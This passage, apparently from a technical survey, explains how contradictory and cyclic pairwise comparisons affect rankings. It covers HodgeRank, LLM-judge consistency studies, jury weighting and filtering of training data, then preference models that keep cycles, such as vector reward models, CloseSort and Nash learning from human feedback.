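HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, also measures how much of the data a ranking can explain. The input is a margin Yᵢⱼ for each compared pair, such as the difference in average ratings or the log-odds that i beats j, and a weight wᵢⱼ, usually the number of comparisons. The method picks the scores s that minimize

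Σ wᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)².

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which computers solve quickly even for long lists.

Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 1. With every pair compared and equal weights, an item's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of items. A's margins are 2 and −1, so its score is 1/3. B's score is 0 and C's is −1/3. The differences between the scores form the ranking part of the comparisons, and whatever remains is the cyclic part:

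| Comparison | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 0.67 | 8.33 |

This is a projection, like the one that repairs probabilities, so the two parts are perpendicular and their squares add up to the total. The cyclic part makes up 8.33/9, or about 93%, of that total. The comparisons still give a ranking of A, B, C, but it accounts for only the remaining 7% or so.

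The cyclic share can be high even without a cycle, because it also reflects margins that don't add up. If A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by only 1, the order is obvious, yet a third of the sum of squared margins is cyclic. The same problem arises when each win counts as a margin of 1, which gives twenty items in perfect order a cyclic share of 30%. The measure therefore suits ratings and log-odds better than wins and losses alone.

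When some pairs have no comparisons, Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic part further, into contradictions within triples and contradictions that appear only in longer loops. For example, A might beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat A, while no one has compared A with C or B with D. No triple shows a contradiction, but no ranking fits all four results. If the contradictions lie mostly within triples, the broad order may be sound even though the order of close neighbours is not. In their example, gourmets may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas but agree that they prefer truffles to all three.

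HodgeRank and the minimum feedback arc set can produce different rankings. Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. The minimum feedback arc set reverses C's win over A, which has the smallest margin, and so ranks A first. HodgeRank ranks B first, with a score of 1 against A's 1/3, because B's large win over C outweighs its loss to A.

Such disagreements may matter less in practice than the quality of the comparisons. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, simulated comparisons of every pair among 50 items with a known order. Bradley–Terry, Rank Centrality and win counts recovered the order almost equally well at every noise level.

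### Removing cycles from judges' verdicts

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested whether removing cycles brings a ranking closer to people's. They used SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that people scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Four language models compared summaries from eight systems on 30 articles, judging each pair three times. The table shows the results for coherence, which here means how well the parts of a text fit together. The last two columns give Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

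| Judge | Triples in a cycle | Articles with a cycle | Worst article | τ with people, win counts | τ after removing cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 3.6% | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 7.1% | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 14.3% | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 30.4% | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Eight systems form 28 pairs, so changing the order of one pair moves τ by 0.071. Removing cycles with an exact minimum feedback arc set therefore corrected one pair for Llama, put one correct pair in the wrong order for GPT-4o-mini, and made no difference for the other two judges, including Mistral. Mistral's ranking matched people's on only 15 of the 28 pairs, little better than chance.

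Gupta and Kumar explain that there was little to repair because the cycles were rare and concentrated in a few articles. On Mistral's worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, while coin-flip verdicts would produce 14 on average. They suggest sending such articles to people instead of repairing the verdicts. Their test involved one overall ranking of the systems, so it doesn't show whether repair would improve the ranking for a single difficult article.

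### Juries of several judges

Another option is to combine several judges and give the more reliable ones more weight. *Who can we trust?* does this with a version of Bradley–Terry called BT-σ, in which each judge k has a number σₖ. The chance that judge k prefers i to j is

1 / (1 + exp((θⱼ − θᵢ)/σₖ)).

If one text scores 1 higher than another, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer it 88% of the time, and a judge with σ = 2 only 62% of the time. The program estimates the scores and each judge's σ together, without human labels. Judges whose probabilities are clear and agree with a shared ranking get a small σ, and their comparisons count in proportion to 1/σ.

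Weighting eight small open-weight judges on SummEval raised the average rank correlation with human scores to 0.505, from 0.494 when all judges counted equally. Most of the gain came from coherence, where the correlation rose from 0.539 to 0.574. The other three criteria changed by about 0.01 or less. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 alone, so the weighting mainly offset the harm from adding weaker judges. Someone without human scores wouldn't know in advance which judge was best, but the weights give some indication. Across the eight judges, 1/σ had a correlation of 0.72 with agreement with people and 0.90 with freedom from cycles.

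The paper also reports a larger gain, from 0.452 for averaging the judges' raw probabilities to 0.494 for Bradley–Terry with equal weights. A correction for position bias, which the paper describes only for the Bradley–Terry versions, is a more likely cause than the consistent ranking the paper credits. When judges compare every pair, as they did here, Bradley–Terry gives the same order as averaging the same probabilities, so imposing a consistent ranking can't explain the gain.

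A jury can't detect a bias that most of its members share, such as a preference for longer texts, because consistently biased judges also receive high weights. *Who can we trust?* acknowledges that without known answers, no method can distinguish a consistently biased majority from a correct one.

### More opponents and reworded prompts

Cycles are especially harmful when a test compares every chatbot with one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. C comes first if the fixed opponent is A, A comes first if it is B, and B comes first if it is C. Xu and colleagues measured this sensitivity in AlpacaEval and recommended a round robin, in which every chatbot faces every other, followed by Bradley–Terry fitting. In the example, this gives a three-way tie. A round robin removes the arbitrary choice of opponent but does not make the individual verdicts more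 accurate. It also requires more comparisons. For 20 chatbots, it needs 190 per prompt instead of 19.

In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) add a prompt filter to the round robin. They took 80 questions in eight categories from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each. Twenty models answered all 400 prompts, and a judge compared every pair of answers to each prompt. In each category, the method keeps the 25 of 50 prompts whose comparisons contain the fewest cycles of three or four models, then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining comparisons.

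They measured success against the ranking from Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. On average, the filter raised the rank correlation with Arena from about 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.83 to 0.86 with M-Prometheus-14B, a small open model. With GPT-5, almost the whole gain came from two categories, writing and information extraction. Small gains and losses in the other six nearly cancelled out, though agreement got clearly worse in humanities.

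The method's default of 25 prompts also gave close to the best match with the same Arena ranking, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. A procedure for choosing the number of prompts without using Arena gave similar numbers for GPT-5 in most categories, but often much smaller ones for M-Prometheus.

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to filter. They assume that every verdict is independently correct with the same probability, which is above one half. If the filter keeps only sets of comparisons without cycles, a majority vote on each pair needs about half as many sets to recover the true order. But with 20 models and verdicts that are right 80% of the time, fewer than one set in a quadrillion would have no cycles, so the practical method keeps the sets with the fewest. Their assumption excludes consistent biases, which the filter can't detect.

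### Filtering the training data

Developers often train a small judge to imitate the verdicts of a larger one, and the small judge may learn the larger one's cycles too. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes contradictory verdicts before training. For each question, it finds groups of responses in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any member to any other. It then ranks the responses in each group by number of wins and deletes the verdicts that disagree with that ranking. This removed about 20% of the verdicts given by the larger judge, Qwen2.5-Max.

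They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either the full or the filtered set of verdicts. After training on the full set, 64.28% of responses were in contradictory groups, compared with 50.50% for the filtered set. Deleting a random 20% of verdicts gave about the same result as deleting none, so it mattered which verdicts were deleted, not just how many.

These percentages are much higher than the SummEval rates because they include every response in a contradictory group. If seven responses are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to one group, although only 14% of the triples are cyclic. Yu and colleagues also treat a pair as tied when the verdict changes with the order of presentation, so position bias raises the percentages further.

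The filter made the small judge more consistent but barely changed its agreement with people, which rose from 66.5% to 67.1%. That is about four more of the roughly 650 test questions and could easily be chance. The larger judge, its teacher, was less consistent, with 68% of responses in contradictory groups, but it agreed with people more often, on 68.9% of questions.

### Ranking people for housing and emergency care

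Contradictory comparisons matter most when the items being ranked are people. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) decide which of two homeless households was more vulnerable or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. Each model judged 40% of the possible pairs, and Rank Centrality turned the judgments into a ranking.

They measured consistency within a run by a coefficient that the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940:

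ζ = 1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number).

A judge without cycles has ζ = 1. For a long list, ζ is about 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are cyclic, so a judge that decides each pair by coin toss scores about 0. Cyclic triples are easy to count when every pair has a verdict. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two, and an item with s wins is that item in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting the sum of these counts from the total number of triples gives the number of cyclic triples.

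They also repeated the whole procedure on a new random sample of pairs and computed Kendall's τ between the two rankings. A judge that invents a new random order for each run would have no cycles, and so a perfect ζ, but its rankings would be unrelated, with τ near zero. Among 698 families, Llama had the higher ζ (0.87 versus Qwen's 0.79), but Qwen's rankings agreed better between runs (τ of 0.93 versus 0.88). For emergency patients, only ζ distinguished the three models, because their agreement between runs was practically the same, at 0.895 to 0.897.

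Pokharel and colleagues recommend starting with about 30 cases and comparing every pair. If ζ is low, they advise against relying on the judge. If ζ is high but repeated rankings differ, the remedy is to collect more comparisons. A small random sample is enough to estimate the share of cyclic triples, because sampled triples are as likely to be cyclic as any others.

For the same reason, their results don't support their conclusion that the models' errors depart from the Bradley–Terry pattern. They based it on the share of cyclic triples, which stayed constant as the number of cases grew but fell in their Bradley–Terry simulations. They varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets, which keeps the expected share constant whatever the errors are like. In the simulations, the share fell because each added item extended the range of scores, so more of the comparisons were easy.

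Both measures assess only consistency. The emergency records included the urgency levels that nurses had assigned, but Pokharel and colleagues did not test how well the models' rankings matched those levels.

### What to report with a repaired ranking

Any of these algorithms can produce a tidy list from badly conflicting comparisons, so whoever publishes the list should also report how much the comparisons conflict. HodgeRank's cyclic share is one measure of this. For the three essays that raters compared ten times per pair, it is 84% when the margins are log-odds. When there are few comparisons, the share can be large by chance, so it needs a benchmark. One can simulate comparisons from the fitted scores, as Chawla and colleagues did when they tested for a single noisy ordering, and calculate the cyclic share of the simulated data.

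Another check is to fit the scores to some of the comparisons and predict the rest. Huang and colleagues test whether these predictions are more accurate than predictions from each pair's own past win rate. If the win rates predict better, the single ranking has lost information about particular pairs. For results on many documents, Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting how many documents contain a cycle and how the cycles are distributed across documents, because one document can have a cycle rate of 30% even when the average is 4%.

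Gupta and Kumar also propose attaching a range to each of a judge's scores, wide enough to contain the human score at least 90% of the time. Setting the width requires some human scores. For fluency, the range covered nearly the whole scale from 1 to 5, which usefully showed that the judge's scores meant little. The ranges are less useful for picking out difficult texts, because for a given judge and criterion, every range extends the same distance above and below the score, except where the scale cuts it off at 1 or 5.

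A ranking should also show which positions are unresolved, and the groups that ELSPR's program finds can help with this. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, the comparisons support placing D last but do not settle the order of the other three, so the ranking can list A, B and C as one group above D.

Pokharel and colleagues point out that when a judge's verdicts contain many cycles, a person's place in the queue depends on how the algorithm happens to resolve them. Marking the groups whose order is unresolved lets a caseworker review those cases or break ties by a rule announced in advance, such as time spent waiting.

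## Preference models that keep the cycles

When comparisons form a cycle, any ranking of the items contradicts at least one comparison. This is reasonable if the contradicted comparisons were mistakes. But if the members of a group sincerely disagree, like the voters in Condorcet's paradox, the cycle correctly describes what majorities prefer, and a ranking discards that information. Some researchers therefore build models that can represent cycles.

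The main proposed use for preference models that keep the cycles is to replace reward models in chatbot training. If a reward model scores one response even slightly higher than the others, training can lead the chatbot to give everyone that response.

### What a single score can represent

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model captures a group's preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. They proved that, if no pair is exactly tied, a model that gives each response a single score can do this if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

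Single scores can't reproduce a cycle, so we only need to prove that they can reproduce preferences without one. If there is no cycle, some response must be unbeaten, because otherwise one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it and would eventually return to an earlier one, completing a cycle. We can give the unbeaten response the top score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest, so that each response scores higher than those it beats.

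Checking groups of three is enough to detect whether there are any cycles. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

The definition depends only on which response wins, not by how much, so it is easier to satisfy than the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. Scores that rank A first, B second and C third agree with the majority in every pair. But with 100 comparisons per pair, B wins 130 times and A only 120, so Bradley–Terry fitting puts B first. A Bradley–Terry reward model can therefore get the order wrong even when there is no cycle.

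### How likely cycles become

Liu, Long and colleagues also studied how the chance of a cycle grows with the number of responses, n. They assume that each rater has a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently of the other raters' rankings. If all rankings are equally likely and there are at least three raters, the probability that the majority preferences contain a cycle is at least

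1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

A calculation for three raters shows why the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the probability is 1/18 if all rankings are equally likely. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate trios, and the chance that none of these is cyclic is (17/18)¹⁰, or 0.56. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 43%. For 99 responses it is at least 84%. With many responses, a reward model will almost certainly get some comparisons wrong, but these may be a small share of the total, because the expected share of trios that are cyclic stays at 1/18 however many responses there are.

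A second version of the result allows some responses to be more popular than others. Each response i has a weight λᵢ, and a rater ranks the responses by repeatedly picking one from those remaining, with probability proportional to its weight. A similar bound holds if all weights lie between two fixed positive limits.

Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences, which is a broader claim than their assumptions support. In the second version of their theorem, a rater places i above j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a single set of scores describes the whole population perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few raters. If the weights λ all differ, a large enough panel would almost certainly have no majority cycles.

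Populations can have real cycles too. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated populations by assigning random shares of people to the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these populations had a majority cycle. The rate in practice depends on how people's opinions are distributed.

### A vector for each response

The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), replaces the single score with a vector, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the response. In the simplest case the vector has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

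xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this way of representing preferences to older work that generalized utility theory to allow cyclic preferences.

Three vectors of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, produce a cycle:

| Response | Vector | Beats | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | B | 0.87 |
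| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | C | 0.87 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | A | 0.87 |

Log-odds of 0.87 correspond to a probability of 70%. In general, each response beats those that lie less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, so following these preferences around the circle leads back to the start. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every vector has the form (score, 1), so the formula gives the difference in scores. These vectors all lie on one line above the origin, so they can't form a circle around it.

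Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of numbers, and the model adds the log-odds from each pair. It can weight the pairs differently for each prompt. With enough numbers per response, the vectors can represent any table of log-odds, cyclic or not.

Unlike a judge that reads both responses together, this design gives consistent probabilities whichever response comes first. It also needs only one vector per response, so comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 100 runs of the model instead of 4,950.

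Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cyclic comparisons built from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They created the cycles by comparing different pairs on different qualities. The General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. A ranking can match at most two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle, so most of the Bradley–Terry models were close to their best possible result. The experiment shows that the vectors can represent cycles, but not that raters' preferences contain any.

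The gain over Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, which tests whether models can recognize the better of two responses, varied between experiments. Zhang and colleagues used a small Gemma model as the base and reported 82.3% for their model and 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both kinds of model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and reported 81.0% and 79.8%. The gap shrank mainly because their Bradley–Terry model scored higher.

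### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues point out that the vector model can't represent some cycles in two dimensions. If A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth response, D, beats all three, their vectors would all have to lie within half a turn counterclockwise of D. But vectors within the same half turn form a ranking, so they can't form a cycle. Vectors with more dimensions can represent some cases of this kind, but no fixed number of dimensions is enough for all of them.

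Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) therefore gives each response both a score r and a vector. In the two-dimensional case, the log-odds are

(rᵢ − rⱼ) + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ).

The first part is a ranking, and the second can represent cycles. If the vectors have length 1, the second part lies between −1 and 1. Giving D a score of 2 and the others 0 then ensures that D beats each of them with log-odds of at least 1, or a probability of at least 73%.

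The two parts correspond to HodgeRank's ranking and cyclic parts only if the vectors average zero. In one trained model, the vectors averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the supposedly cyclic part also contained some of the ranking. Its size is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclic the preferences are.

The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder test that mostly asks a model to pick the best of four responses. For the two models that use vectors, it gives the accuracy for the better of two vector lengths.

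| Preference model | Based on Gemma 2B | Based on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| HRC | 57.63% | 70.95% |

HRC's gains over Bradley–Terry were 1.70 and 0.85 percentage points. Differences this small may depend on details of the training. For example, removing the requirement that the longer vectors have norm 1 raised the Llama version's score by 0.58 points. Huang, Li and colleagues also highlight the Llama version's improvement on questions with several equally good answers, from 73.53% to 74.51%, which is one more correct answer out of 102.

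It is also unclear whether modelling cycles caused any of these gains. Both versions of RewardBench divide responses into better and worse ones, so a reward model with the right scores could answer every question correctly. The gains may instead come from the extra numbers making the model more flexible.

The chatbots that Huang, Li and colleagues trained with HRC give another reason for doubt. In the best schedule, the cyclic part had a weight of zero in the first of three training rounds and only 0.42 in the last, when the ranking part had 1.58. With the Llama-based preference model, the chatbot trained on this schedule won 41.9% of comparisons in AlpacaEval, after a correction for length. Equal weights gave 40.6%, the same as Bradley–Terry, and reversing the schedule to favour the cyclic part gave 38.7%.

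### One list from cyclic preferences

A model that allows cycles can still produce a single list. Under maximum likelihood, the best order is the one with the largest total log-odds, adding up the log-odds that each item beats every item below it. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem with log-odds as the weights, which is hard in general, but Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, found a fast exact method for items that each have one vector in the plane. Their algorithm, CloseSort, works like this:

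1. Add up all the vectors and reverse the direction of the sum to get a closing vector.
2. Sort all the vectors, including the closing one, counterclockwise by angle.
3. Read off the items in order, starting just after the closing vector.

Suppose the vectors are (4, −3) for A, (1, 3) for B, (−3, −4) for C and (0, 2) for D. They sum to (2, −2), so the closing vector is (−2, 2). Going counterclockwise from the closing vector, CloseSort gives the order C, A, B, D, which has a total of 39 in units chosen to give whole numbers. The order A, B, D, C agrees with five of the six comparisons, one more than CloseSort's order, but its total is only 11 because it reverses the largest win, C's over A. The two wins that CloseSort reverses, B's and D's over C, are much smaller.

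The method works because the total is twice the signed area of the polygon formed by laying the vectors end to end and adding a closing vector. Sorting the sides by angle maximizes this area. In the symmetric three-way cycle, the closing vector is zero, so the list can start with any of the three items.

Earlier exact methods for this kind of preference used only the direction of each comparison. On random examples, they missed the most likely order 15% of the time with four items and 64% of the time with 32. CloseSort needs a comparison for every pair.

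Liu, Chen and Yan also applied it to 3,600 sets of comparisons by language-model judges, each covering seven chatbots of similar quality and five questions. Majorities formed a cycle in 1,249 sets. Only 103 of these still had a cycle after the researchers replaced each set's log-odds with the closest table that one vector per chatbot could produce. Most of the cycles were therefore a minor part of the data, which would be expected if they came from the noise of using only five questions. On the cyclic sets, CloseSort's lists fitted the original comparisons better than those of common methods such as Bradley–Terry, but this doesn't show that the lists were closer to the chatbots' true quality.

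### Choosing a mixture of responses

A chatbot doesn't need a complete list, since it only has to decide how often to give each response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a mixture of responses that no other response or mixture beats on average. If P(π beats π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a response drawn from mixture π to one drawn from π′, they choose π to solve

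max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a mixture and try to produce the preferred response.

In the three-vector example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving each response. The mixture's win rates are

- against A: 0.5 + 0.2(c − b)
- against B: 0.5 + 0.2(a − c)
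- against C: 0.5 + 0.2(b − a).

The three differences in brackets add up to zero, so if any of them is positive, another is negative. The worst win rate can reach 0.5 only if all three are zero, which requires giving each response a third of the time.

When the win rates in a cycle are uneven, the equilibrium mixture can disagree with the Bradley–Terry ranking. For the essays from the previous section, A beat B 80% of the time, B beat C 80% of the time and C beat A 60% of the time. In the equilibrium mixture, A and C each have probability 3/7 and B has probability 1/7. Bradley–Terry ranked C last, but C is valuable in the mixture because it beats A.

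Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture represents a divided population better than a single response. In their example, three groups have preferences that together form a cycle. If one group has 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, a chatbot trained to maximize a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the same response, and a slight change in the group sizes can switch it entirely to another. The Nash mixture keeps the probability of each response close to one third.

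If one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium always gives that response, even if some of the others form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is a single response only in this case, again assuming no ties. Under their assumptions about random rankings, the chance that such a winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. But this result, too, assumes a panel of fixed size. If the responses have unequal weights and there are enough raters, the response with the largest weight almost certainly wins.

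The mixture can cycle if an algorithm keeps increasing the probability of responses that do well against the current mixture. When A becomes too common, C does best and becomes more common, which then favours B, and then A again. Nash-MD instead compares responses with a blend of the current chatbot and its original version. Munos and colleagues proved that, with a penalty for moving away from the original version, the mixture converges. Their proof applies to a table with a separate probability for each response, not to a neural network.

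Munos and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on text summarization, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. In 60% of comparisons, PaLM 2 chose the summary from the best Nash-MD model over one from a model trained with an ordinary reward. They caution that the experiment was meant to show how the method works, not to show that it is better, because the two approaches used different preference models.

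### When the cycle is a mistake

The case for keeping cycles is weakest when they come from position bias or ties, as many of the language-model judges' violations did. A flexible model trained on these judgments will learn the errors too. Skew-symmetry keeps the model's preference the same when the two options are swapped, but the model can still reproduce a cycle that position bias put into its training data.

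Mixing responses can make such errors harmful. Suppose a judge's verdicts on three answers to a factual question form a symmetric cycle, and only one answer is correct. The Nash mixture picks each answer equally often, so it is wrong two thirds of the time. A ranking might also put a wrong answer first, but a developer who treated the cycle as a warning could check the facts.

Even when the disagreement is real, a mixture gives different users different answers to the same question without regard to what each of them wants. If three equal groups have the rankings in the voting paradox, any single response is the first choice of one group, the second choice of another and the last choice of the third. Under the mixture, everyone gets their first, second and last choices equally often. This is fairer than giving everyone the same response, but the average disappointment is the same. A chatbot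 that had access to each user's group could give everyone their first choice.

Greater flexibility may also make other biases worse. Zhang and colleagues trained one chatbot with a small General Preference Model and another with a Bradley–Terry model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the first chatbot beat a fixed opponent more often than the second did (45.6% versus 42.1%), but its responses were 17% longer. After a correction for length, it won less often (36.1% versus 40.0%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the General Preference Model may reward thorough answers more, but it could also have learned to reward length itself.

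None of these papers tests whether modelling cycles improves people's judgments or predicts their later choices better than a ranking does. The chatbot comparisons all used language models as judges. Huang, Li and colleagues had one person judge 500 pairs of responses, and that person agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 442 of them, but this tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge, not the preference model. To test the preference model directly, researchers could ask people to repeat their comparisons in both orders, then check whether a model with cycles predicts the new answers better than Bradley–Terry does.
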